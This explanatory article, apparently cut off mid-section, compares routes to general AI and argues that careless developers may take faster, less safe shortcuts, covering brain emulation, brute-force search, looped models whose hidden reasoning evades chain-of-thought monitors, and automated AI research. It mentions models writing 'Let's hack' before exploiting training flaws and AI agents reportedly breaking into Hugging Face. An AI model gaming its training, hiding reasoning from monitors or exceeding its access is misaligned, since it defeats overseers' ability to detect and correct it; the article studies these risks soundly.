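# Shortcuts to artificial general intelligence taken by less careful developers

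## Routes to general intelligence and why their order matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Engineers might try to build it by training ever larger models, borrowing some of the brain's methods, or copying a particular person's brain into software. These approaches differ in how soon they could succeed and how safe the result would be. People who study the risks of AI have long worried that developers who care little about safety will take whichever approach is fastest. A careful developer who chooses a safer approach may then reach AGI second, and may even have helped the first developer succeed.

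Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI era. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The concern about routes holds whichever of these views is right, provided that some future system will be powerful enough for the way it is built to matter a great deal.

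### The three routes of the older literature

A route is a technical approach to AGI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes that differ in how much they take from the human brain.

Developers who build AI from scratch design or train a system that copies little or nothing of how the brain works. The literature also calls this de novo AI. Eth thinks that sufficiently advanced computing hardware and AI research would be enough to build it. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), described two very different approaches in an article for The Conversation. In the mathematical approach, programmers reason from first principles and would ideally prove theorems about how their system will behave. In the brute-force approach, they rely on massive computing power, for example by running genetic algorithms,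 which generate many candidate programs, keep the best and vary them again.

Brain-like AI, or neuromorphic AI, copies some of the brain's working principles without copying a person. Bostrom pointed out that scientists already know a few of these principles: the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it handles perception in a hierarchy. Perhaps only a few more remain to be found, and a programmer who knew them could build a working system without getting the biological details right. This route needs hardware and neuroscience, particularly neuroscience that explains why a circuit does what it does.

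Whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, exact enough to think and behave as that person does. In the procedure Bostrom sketched, technicians would vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices through an array of microscopes. Software would trace the neural connections in the images. Engineers would then combine the resulting map with models of how each type of neuron works and run the emulation on a very large computer. Eth observes that emulation requires less conceptual understanding than brain-like AI but more knowledge of detail.

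*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the state of the field in 2026, separates two problems. The first is scanning the brain to map which of its 86 billion neurons connect to which, through some 170 trillion synapses, and how strongly. The second is finding the rules by which neurons compute and change over time, without which a perfect scan is useless. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, yet the best simulation of the worm reproduces only basic movement and cannot learn. The memo puts human emulation decades away unless AGI comes first and speeds up the work.

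Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, belong with AI built from scratch. The boundary is a little blurred, because these models are neural networks trained partly by reinforcement, which gives them two of the features on Bostrom's list. But they get their abilities by learning from what people have written rather than from measurements of a brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* distinguishes fairly accurate imitation of people from a system that works, and generalizes, the way a human mind does, and says the imitation is much easier to get. Within the from-scratch route, language models are closer to Bostrom's brute-force version than to his mathematical one. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues, and developers learn much of what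 a new model can do by testing it afterwards.

### Shortcuts and cutting corners

A shortcut is a route that reaches AGI sooner than a safer one because it requires less understanding or less control of the result. Bostrom's comparison of brain-like AI with the mathematical approach gives an example. A student who works out the answers to an exam probably has to understand more than one who copies from a classmate. Developers who copy the brain's solutions could likewise succeed without knowing in any depth why their system works. Bostrom objected to brute force for the same reason, because enough hardware can substitute for insight.

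Whether a route counts as a shortcut depends on the route it is compared with. Eth regards emulation as safer than AI built from scratch, and on that view today's language models are a shortcut. Bostrom was more doubtful about emulation, and ranked brain-like AI as less safe than either emulation or AI built from scratch.

Cutting corners differs from taking a shortcut because the developer skips tests or safeguards but stays on the same route. A contested example dates from early 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, revised its safety policy. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026) recounts that critics took the change as a sign that competition was trumping principle, and that Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who accepted much of the responsibility for the change, explained his reasons. Even if the critics are right, Anthropic did not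 take a shortcut in the sense used here, because it kept building the same kind of system.

Skipping a test and taking a shortcut call for different remedies. A developer who has skipped a test can run it later, but one who has taken a shortcut may run every test and still lack the understanding that the slower route would have required them to gain. A developer can also do both, and the pressures that encourage one tend to encourage the other.

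### The argument

With these terms in place, the worry comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some faster routes to AGI are less safe than slower ones.
2. Developers who give little weight to safety will take the faster routes.
3. The first route to succeed largely decides the outcome.
4. Work on a safer route can help those who are on a faster one.

Therefore a careful developer's choice of a safer route need not make that route come first, and may do harm.

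The argument goes back to a talk by Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Carl Shulman. Both were then on the staff of the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Salamon gave the talk at AGI-11, a research conference in Mountain View, California, whose *Schedule* (2011) lists it for Thursday 4 August. MIRI (2014) released the video and transcript in January 2014.

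Salamon's June 2011 abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, discussed only the attractions of emulation. It reported that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. In her talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon also asked, "If it is safe, can we make it come first?" She told the audience that she was most uncertain about this part. Three years later, Bostrom discussed the same problem at greater length in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He treated emulation as one of several technologies whose promotion might backfire, and did not reach a firm conclusion on whether promoting it would reduce the total risk.

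The usual reason to expect faster routes to be more dangerous is that developers may understand less of what they build. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's chapter, explains that the more hardware developers have at a given date, the less they need to understand to build a machine intelligence, and the likelier they are to use brute force. Salamon's abstract describes the reverse effect, in which fast-running emulated researchers could do a great deal of thinking per unit of computing power, which would favour deep theory over hardware-intensive methods in the design of later systems. The premise is only that some faster routes are less safe. A fast route could still be the safest, and anyone who believes in such a route need not follow the argument further.

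The claim about careless developers rests on incentives. According to Salamon, an arms race rewards those who drop safety for speed. Eth expects that firms in a tight race might come to see safeguards as luxuries. Both are describing cutting corners, and the claim extends the same incentive to the choice of route. This is plausible but doesn't follow automatically, because a firm can drop a test in an afternoon, while changing routes may require new staff, new equipment and years of work. Still, the claim requires only one careless developer with the means to finish. Bostrom worried that cheap hardware would give small projects a better chance, because he thought they were less likely to be safety-conscious.

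The argument that order matters depends largely on the first success being decisive. Salamon offered four reasons to expect AGI to bring fast change. People can copy a digital mind across all the hardware available; they can run it on faster machines; many copies of one mind may cooperate more easily than many people do; and an AI as able as its designers could start improving itself. Together these could turn one developer's modest lead over the next into an enormous one. She said the United States was four years ahead of the runner-up in building the atomic bomb. With emulated researchers running a thousand times faster than people, a developer with that lead would have four thousand years of working time. She meant this as a hopeful case, in which the leader spends the time on safety, but a careless leader would have the same advantage.

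This premise is uncertain. Eth doubts that the first emulations could take over anything, since billions of human-level minds already exist and none has done so. Salamon called emulation an unstable state because emulated researchers would go on to design AGI, and Bostrom weighed the danger of this second transition, to more powerful AI built from scratch. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that if progress continues to accelerate after human-level AGI, the future may be better described as a series of transformative changes than as one large step. In that case, the first route to succeed would still shape what follows, but others would have more chances to correct it.

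The remaining premise concerns spillover, where progress on one route also speeds up another. Bostrom calls this link technology coupling. Salamon named hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as inputs to emulation, and conceded that all three would also speed up brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the point with partial brain emulations, meaning models of some parts or functions of the brain, or the knowledge needed to make them. Researchers will almost certainly have these well before they can emulate a whole person, and other developers can use them.

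The first two premises, that a faster route exists and that somebody is on it, are enough to show that choosing the safer route may fail to put it first. The third explains why coming second would matter. Spillover could make work on the safer route harmful rather than just wasted. Suppose, for illustration, that the safer route is thirty years from success and the shortcut twenty. A large research programme brings the safer route ten years closer and, through spillover, the shortcut five years closer. The shortcut still comes first, but in fifteen years instead of twenty, so everyone has five fewer years to prepare. To reverse the order, the programme would have to speed up the safer route by over ten years more than it speeds up the shortcut.

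Salamon left her audience with the question of which route the extra effort would accelerate more, and by how much. Eth favours faster progress on emulation only if emulation gains substantially on brain-like AI as a result, and brain-like AI becomes no likelier to arrive first. The argument's conclusion is worded with "may" because the four premises don't determine these effects.

### Two responses

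A careful developer who takes the argument seriously has two main options. One is to pursue the safer route anyway and try to get there first. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck for emulation and suggested that more research funding could ease it. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) covered brain emulation, brain mapping and brain–computer interfaces, with AI safety as its stated purpose.

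The other option is for careful developers to take the fast route themselves. The argument is that less careful developers will take it anyway, so it is better if the leader is someone who will handle the results responsibly and can use any lead to make the system safe.

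## Three current candidates for a shortcut

Both responses assume that a developer can recognize a shortcut before anyone has finished taking it. Three candidates are plausible in late 2026: using computing power in place of insight, letting models reason in numbers that people can't read, and handing AI research over to AI. A method fits the argument if it is faster and less safe than the alternatives and if a developer who cares little about safety could use it.

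### Brute-force computing

Bostrom claimed that hardware can replace understanding. *Superintelligence 27* pictures this trade-off as a curve on which every point is a combination of hardware and software that gives the same performance at a task such as the board game Go. A developer with unlimited hardware can get by with worse algorithms. As hardware gets cheaper, developers need less insight, and small, less careful projects can compete with large ones. Bostrom also worried that if computing power is plentiful when the first machine intelligence appears, its abilities could grow very quickly and people would have less time to respond.

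*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed a method that relies on this trade-off, an AI-generating algorithm that would produce general AI by searching for it. Clune contrasted this with the manual path, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and must then combine dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine. His algorithm would search for the structure of a neural network, the rule by which the network learns, and the environments in which it practises. Researchers had done very little work on the environments. One early program that influenced Clune generated an expanding set of mazes, each solvable by at least one artificial agent. A full version would keep generating tasks until an agent that began with no skills had become generally intelligent. As evidence that this can work, Clune cited Darwinian evolution, which produced the human mind.

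Clune thought this path more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though he was very uncertain. In computer vision and other fields, systems that learned from data had overtaken hand-designed ones, and he expected the same to happen in the design of AI. Small teams could start immediately, whereas the manual path might eventually need a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. The main obstacle was computing power. The manual path needs less of it, while the search might need orders of magnitude more than anyone had in 2019.

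He also thought his own proposal was the more dangerous of the two. A search could produce nothing of interest for years and then, once the right parts were in place, suddenly make runaway progress that the scientist responsible discovered only afterwards. Researchers would have less control over the resulting AI's values. If agents had to compete to survive in a simulated world, the winners might be violent or deceptive because those traits helped them win. Some organizations might use harsh competition despite the risk if it was the faster way to general AI, or if people merely believed it was. Clune added that people who build a machine piece by piece usually understand it better, but conceded that this might not matter much because ordinary neural networks were already hard to understand.

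He published anyway because he found it hard to imagine that society would leave the fastest path alone, and he thought people would prepare better if they knew about it. He acknowledged that very intelligent people disagreed with this decision.

The leading systems in 2026 combine features of both paths, since people design the networks and the networks learn their abilities from data. Brute force has so far favoured large developers. The computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a project that matched the leaders and then kept its computing power constant would have about a thousandth of theirs five years later. Cheaper hardware lets small projects repeat what the leaders did some years before, but that matters less if the first success decides the outcome. Bostrom's worry about understanding has held up better than his worry about small projects,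 though that could change if somebody finds a search method as efficient as Clune hoped.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of text

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these numbers in turn, and the model picks the next token from the final layer's output. It then adds that token to the text and starts again from the first layer. A single pass allows only a limited number of steps in a row, so on a hard problem the model writes down intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and reads them back in on later passes, much as a person uses scratch paper.

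*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is useful to overseers. Its contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. In an ordinary model, results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the written tokens, so any sufficiently long reasoning has to pass through text. Because the model learned from human writing, it also tends to use words in their usual senses. A second program can read this text and flag signs of trouble. For example, models that were about to exploit a flaw in their training sometimes wrote "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues considered the method incomplete, since a model might do the incriminating part of its reasoning internally, and some harmful acts need little reasoning. They also warned that designs which reason in internal numbers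 could lose the benefit altogether.

The best-known design of this kind is the looped transformer, which sends the numbers through the same layers several times before picking a token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Ouro-2.6B, a small ByteDance model that runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. People can't read the reasoning that happens between loops, which researchers call neuralese. A more radical design drops the written steps. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to fill 64 slots with numbers, revise them all together over two rounds, and only then start writing its answer.

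How much faster this makes a model depends on the measure. Grau García and colleagues' model finished its reasoning about 42 times faster than a version that wrote out its steps, and did about as well on coding tests (63.6% against 63.2%). Its overall throughput rose by only 9.2%, probably because it still had to write its answers one token at a time. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

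Looping also lets a small model use more computation on a hard question. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), by Geiping and colleagues, described a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), running it for 50 loops used as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. That comparison covers computation, not ability, and each loop adds delay and can increase memory use. More loops don't always help. In Grau García and colleagues' simpler version of the design, scores peaked at three loops and were lower at eight.

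In September 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI disputed the report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). But Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny that Astra used looping. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in a single pass, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning.

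*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. At that rate, twice the layers would allow tasks about six times as long, although repeated layers would probably add less than new ones, according to the post. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI had chosen a low number of loops and could easily increase it. Published research gives some reason to doubt that developers would increase it very much. Geiping's model averaged 32 loops in training, but Ouro uses four by default, and Loopie, a much larger model from July 2026, uses two.

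These questions became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network think tank, believes reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the example it would set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. They have access to the method because academics have published the designs and anyone can download Ouro. Developers also have a commercial reason to hide reasoning, because rivals find it harder to train a cheaper copy of a model whose reasoning they can't see.

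OpenAI researchers have since reported that Astra's chains of thought are substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. It is unclear whether looping is the cause. Wang and colleagues tested this on Ouro. They gave it a question with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and told it not to reveal what had determined its answer. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought disclosed that Ouro had relied on the guess.

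Their score allows for questions that the model would have got right anyway. If it answers correctly 80% of the time with the guess and 20% without, the guess accounts for at least three quarters of its correct answers. A monitor that flags three quarters of those answers scores 100%, and one that flags 30% scores 40%. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of loops in the smaller Ouro model from four to eight, the score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. It hardly changed on five of the eight kinds of task. In general, looped models were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

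That result fits the view of Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, that looping doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning and that making a model bigger would have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026, points the same way. It found that models which predict text better can also do more without writing their reasoning down. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated models' poor control over what they wrote as a reassuring limitation, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase that control. OpenAI concluded in November that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In December, draganover's *Hillclimbing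 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

Hidden reasoning meets the definition of a shortcut because it saves computing power, it takes away readable reasoning that overseers rely on, and careless developers can copy it. It is more than cutting corners because running more tests afterwards wouldn't make the reasoning readable again. But a careful developer who refuses to use loops will still lose some readability just by training better models, so refusing protects less than it appears to. Training may recover part of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that an explicit training objective made chains of thought more informative, even in models where they had degraded, but it isn't yet known how well the gains survive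 further training.

### AI research done by AI

Clune wanted an algorithm to take over much of the work of designing AI. Developers are now handing parts of that work to language-model agents instead. In September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

How much time this saves depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If agents did half of a project's work instantly, people would still need half the original time for the rest, so the project would finish at most twice as fast. The gain grows steeply as the human share shrinks. If agents did 90% of the work instantly, the project would finish at most ten times as fast. In practice, agents take time too, and somebody has to check their results.

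The argument that this is dangerous is that safety work may not keep up. Suppose that making AI more capable and learning to control it would each take ten years at human speed. If agents make the first five times faster and the second only twice as fast, the capable system arrives in two years and the means to control it in five. There is some reason to expect such an imbalance. An agent can try thousands of changes and keep those that raise a test score, but no simple score shows whether a system will behave well in untested situations. Outside reviews and legislation also still move at human speed.

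According to Kahn, Pachocki published a warning about the risks of faster progress at the same time as OpenAI's account appeared, and called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

Developers can also set the same agents to work on safety, which is what Salamon hoped emulated researchers would do. Whether automated research makes AI less safe therefore depends largely on how a developer divides the agents' effort, and a developer that cares little about safety will put most of it into capability. Such a developer can still use the method, since any company that trains capable language models can also run them as research agents.

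Unlike the other candidates, automated research isn't tied to any one approach. Agents could help emulate a brain, prove theorems about a system's behaviour, or train larger models. Automated research becomes a shortcut when people no longer follow the agents' work but accept it anyway, because the developer then reaches the result sooner by understanding less of it. A developer whose staff insist on following every step speeds up less, which gives less careful rivals an advantage.

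### Is language-model training itself a shortcut?

Much of the definition already fits how developers train language models. Engineers choose the network's structure, the data and the goal of training, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well. Nobody designs the resulting abilities or can fully explain them. The opening part of Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) is headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". In Bostrom's exam comparison, these developers have copied the answers from human writing without working out how people arrive at them. Training models this way has also been much faster than emulating a brain or proving theorems about a design.

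The opposing argument is that what language models copied from people has made them safer than older authors had reason to expect. The mathematical approach would have required people to specify what the system should do, and a blind search like Clune's could have produced a mind with no human concepts. In 2019, Clune listed generating text, recognizing images and playing Go as tasks on which no amount of computing would suddenly make a machine sentient. But he suggested that an AI trained partly on material from the internet might communicate with people and understand them better. Korbak and colleagues make a related point about oversight, that one might hope to understand language models more easily than other kinds of AI because they work through human language. Training shaped earlier models almost entirely through data that people had written or judged.

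This argument is more convincing about intelligibility than about values. A model that learned from human writing will probably express its reasoning in terms people recognize, but human writing is also full of deception and cruelty, which a model can learn to imitate. Even a model that imitates people well may not generalize as they would in new situations.

Language-model training is probably less safe than a design whose behaviour the builders could prove and, on Eth's view, less safe than an exact emulation. It looks safer than Clune's search, even though it has also been faster. The safety advantage may not last. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that large-scale reinforcement learning was moving training away from human data, because it rewards a model for reaching the right result however it gets there. The more of a model's ability comes from such trial and error, the less its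 developers can count on the influence of human text, and the closer they come to the kind of search that worried Clune.

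## Why copying part of the brain may be faster and less safe than copying all of it

Language models get their human qualities from text, but earlier writers expected engineers to get these qualities from the brain. Their main example of a shortcut is brain-like AI, which would copy only what makes people intelligent. This should take less work than emulating a whole person, but it could leave out whatever makes people kind.

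### What each route requires

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) count a model as an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. They contrast an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the language model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it has none.

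To build such a model, researchers have to record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map the connections between them, and fit a computer model to both sets of data. Recording has to come first, because slicing the brain to map it destroys it. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, add that the emulation will need a simulated body and surroundings.

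Mapping the brain's wiring is further along than recording its activity. Biologists have complete wiring diagrams for the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. In people, the largest volume imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best result for the roundworm, which has only about 300 neurons, is roughly half. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all 70 million neurons of a mouse. They suggest that researchers use small animals to learn how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry, then apply this to larger brains.

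An emulation also needs rules for how the brain changes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats these rules as the critical uncertainty. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over a few milliseconds. But connections between neurons grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days. A model without these slower changes might act plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form memories. The rules are hard to work out because the imaging methods that show synapses clearly also destroy the tissue, so scientists can't look at the same synapse again a day later.

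Brain-like AI doesn't need most of this. Eth points out that it doesn't have to match anybody's brain one-to-one. If developers don't understand how part of the brain works, they can write a different algorithm that does the same job. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, compares this to the Wright brothers, who took a lot from large soaring birds but left out the flapping. Testing is also simpler, because developers can check whether a brain-like system solves problems, whereas testers of an emulation must establish that it thinks and remembers like a particular person and will keep developing as that person would.

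Emulation might still come before brain-like AI, because it requires less conceptual understanding. But it may have to wait for nanoscale probes. Eth argues that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, and that scientists will probably need such probes to study it in a living brain. Brain-like AI is less likely to need them. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote a roadmap for emulation in 2008, thought that many automated microscopes in parallel, together with laboratory experiments on neurons, could be enough. If they are right, emulation is at less of a disadvantage, but it still requires far more data, and much of that data would also help people looking for general principles.

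### Eth's J-shaped curve

Bostrom ranked brain-like AI as the least safe of the three routes. A system modelled loosely on the brain would be messier than a well-designed one built from scratch, so its developers would find it harder to give it the values they wanted. An emulation might be messier still, but unlike brain-like AI, it would already have compassion and other human values, to the extent that the original person had them.

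Eth drew this as a curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. As similarity increases, the system gets messier and harder to align with arbitrary values, which steadily lowers safety. Inherited human values raise safety, but only slightly until the copy is very close. Together, these effects produce a J-shaped curve on which brain-like AI is the least safe, AI built from scratch is in the middle and emulation is the safest. Bostrom agreed that brain-like AI is the least safe but, partly because of the second transition, seemed to prefer AI built from scratch to emulation.

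A made-up formula shows how the effects combine. Suppose safety equals 1 − *x* + 1.5*x*⁴, where *x* is similarity, from 0 for AI built from scratch to 1 for a perfect emulation. The term −*x* is the safety lost to the mess, and 1.5*x*⁴ is the safety gained from inherited values. AI built from scratch then scores 1 and a perfect emulation 1.5. The lowest score, about 0.59, comes at a similarity of about 0.55, where a slightly closer copy gains as much from human values as it loses through added mess. A partial copy would need a similarity of about 0.87 to be as safe as AI built from scratch.

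*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* puts the danger zone anywhere between 5% and 95% of the way to a solution. The particular numbers are meaningless, but if there is any such zone, an emulation project that stops partway can leave people less safe than if it had never started.

Eth had no measurements to plot, so the curve is only as good as the reasoning behind it. One weakness is that it treats similarity to the brain as a single quantity. Two systems could have the same position on the horizontal axis but differ greatly in safety, if one learned like a brain but had no human drives and the other had human drives but learned artificially. Developers who want capability have more reason to copy the brain's learning than its drives, so Bostrom's ranking is a reasonable prediction about the brain-like systems people will actually build, but it doesn't show that every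 possible brain-like system would be that dangerous.

### Three benefits claimed for emulation

The right-hand end of the curve is high only if emulations would be safer than other AI. Bostrom considered three reasons to think so, which *Superintelligence 27* summarizes along with his objections. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience could contribute to AI safety, discusses similar reasons and finds each easy to fault.

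People might understand an emulation better than an unfamiliar kind of AI, because they have spent their lives predicting what other people will do. Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists could help screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Bostrom objected that an emulation would be much harder to predict once engineers had modified it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that even an unmodified emulation might be hard to follow if it ran much faster than a person.

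Bostrom also argued that developers can carefully design AI that they understand. They could do this, but the companies that train today's language models have not, so this objection has less force now than it had against the mathematical approach. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* still favours language models on this point, because overseers can see far more of a model's internal states than of a person's and will have put much more effort into testing the model.

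Another claimed benefit is that emulations would inherit human values. Eth hopes that people would choose to emulate those who are unusually ethical. Bostrom replied that humans are often not very nice, and that preserving someone's values might require a more exact copy than preserving their ability to work. If so, a company could have a profitable emulation before it had a trustworthy one. Eth also acknowledges that in the society of emulations described in *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson, market forces favour the most profitable workers over the most ethical. Hanson, however, thinks, on weaker evidence, that most of these workers would be more trustworthy and law-abiding than people are today.

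How exact the copy has to be depends partly on biology. Eth expects an emulation to tolerate minor mistakes because the brain itself does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* accepts this for the brain's moment-to-moment working, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but is more doubtful about the rules by which the brain changes. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a small variation in a single enzyme can measurably affect how someone thinks. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble a person on long-term medication, recognizably the same but with altered learning, emotions and personality. This problem seems to me more serious than the one Bostrom raises about human nature, because it applies even if the developers choose an excellent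 person to copy.

Emulation might also lead to a slower take-off, meaning that AI would take longer to get from human level to far beyond it. Eth expects the brain's messy structure to limit how quickly anyone could improve an emulation. The take-off might also be slower because emulations would use hardware less efficiently, leaving less spare computing power for sudden growth, or because they would be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. Bostrom wasn't convinced that the take-off would be slower. He also thought that although a slow take-off would give people more time to keep control, it would make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which he considered bad.

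Estimates of running speed now give this benefit more support. Salamon's example of a four-year lead assumed emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people. The 2026 memo's estimate is about five times human speed with current connections between chips, so four years would give the emulated researchers twenty years of working time. An emulation that slow is less likely to get out of control, but it is also much less useful to a careful developer who hopes to use the lead for safety research.

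### When a human emulation might arrive and what it would cost

A workshop described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the first human emulation might come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars.

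He calls these figures optimistic, and they depend on success with smaller brains. Researchers would first have to emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, which he thinks possible in three to eight years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of such a project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A mouse might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars. Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would move it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

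Falling costs are a good reason to take the estimate seriously. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a wiring diagram of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost at least $7 billion. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes show the synapses. They can also label neurons with proteins that make the cells easier to tell apart. A program from Google Research cuts human proofreading about eightyfold.

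But a human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's. Schons extrapolates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about a hundred billion dollars at current prices for microscopes and storage. His estimate of tens of billions for a complete emulation therefore assumes that costs will keep falling. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as its recent progress might suggest, because much of the work is handling tissue, and AI can't speed up the chemical reactions involved.

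His estimate is also for something less than whole brain emulation as defined here. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first emulations would be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality. Eth places a generic human brain somewhere between brain-like AI and the emulation of an individual, so it may still be in the dip of the J-curve or only partway up the far side. Nobody could make it safer by choosing a trustworthy person to copy. The 2026 memo says the emulation's synapses would probably also be frozen, leaving it unable to learn, but Schons lists changes in wiring among the things an emulation must model.

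Running an emulation would be expensive too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The main constraint is memory. The state of the brain's synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so even 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips. The lower estimates assume that engineers can safely leave out the weakest synapses. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. With 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026, developers could run about twenty emulations.

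In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China carried out the nearest thing to a trial run, simulating 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. They used simplified neurons with far fewer synapses than real ones, and estimated the wiring from a brain scan much too coarse to show individual cells. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate.

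Brain-like AI could be far cheaper to run than a full emulation because it would leave out most of the biological detail. The memo cites philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10¹⁵ operations per second may be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, roughly a thousandth of what the memo's emulation needs. Nobody knows whether such a compact version is possible, but a developer looking for one would have a strong financial reason to drop any part of the brain that didn't contribute to useful work.

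These figures make it unlikely that emulation will be the first route to AGI. According to the memo, AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years. The memo estimates that a human emulation would then take at least six more months, and probably over a year, even with AGI's help, because neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice. Spending on the scale of today's AI investment could bring emulation forward considerably, but fewer than 500 people now work directly on it. If that doesn't change, a developer who chooses emulation over brain-like AI would reach AGI decades later.

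### Is brain-like AI really the worst route?

If emulation is out of reach for now, the practical comparison is between brain-like AI and AI built from scratch. *Anthropomorphic Reasoning About Neuromorphic AGI Safety* (2017) defends the brain-like route. As the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes its argument, people already know a great deal about human drives and could use this knowledge to anticipate the dangers of a brain-like system and plan its training, whereas they would have to start from nothing with an unfamiliar design.

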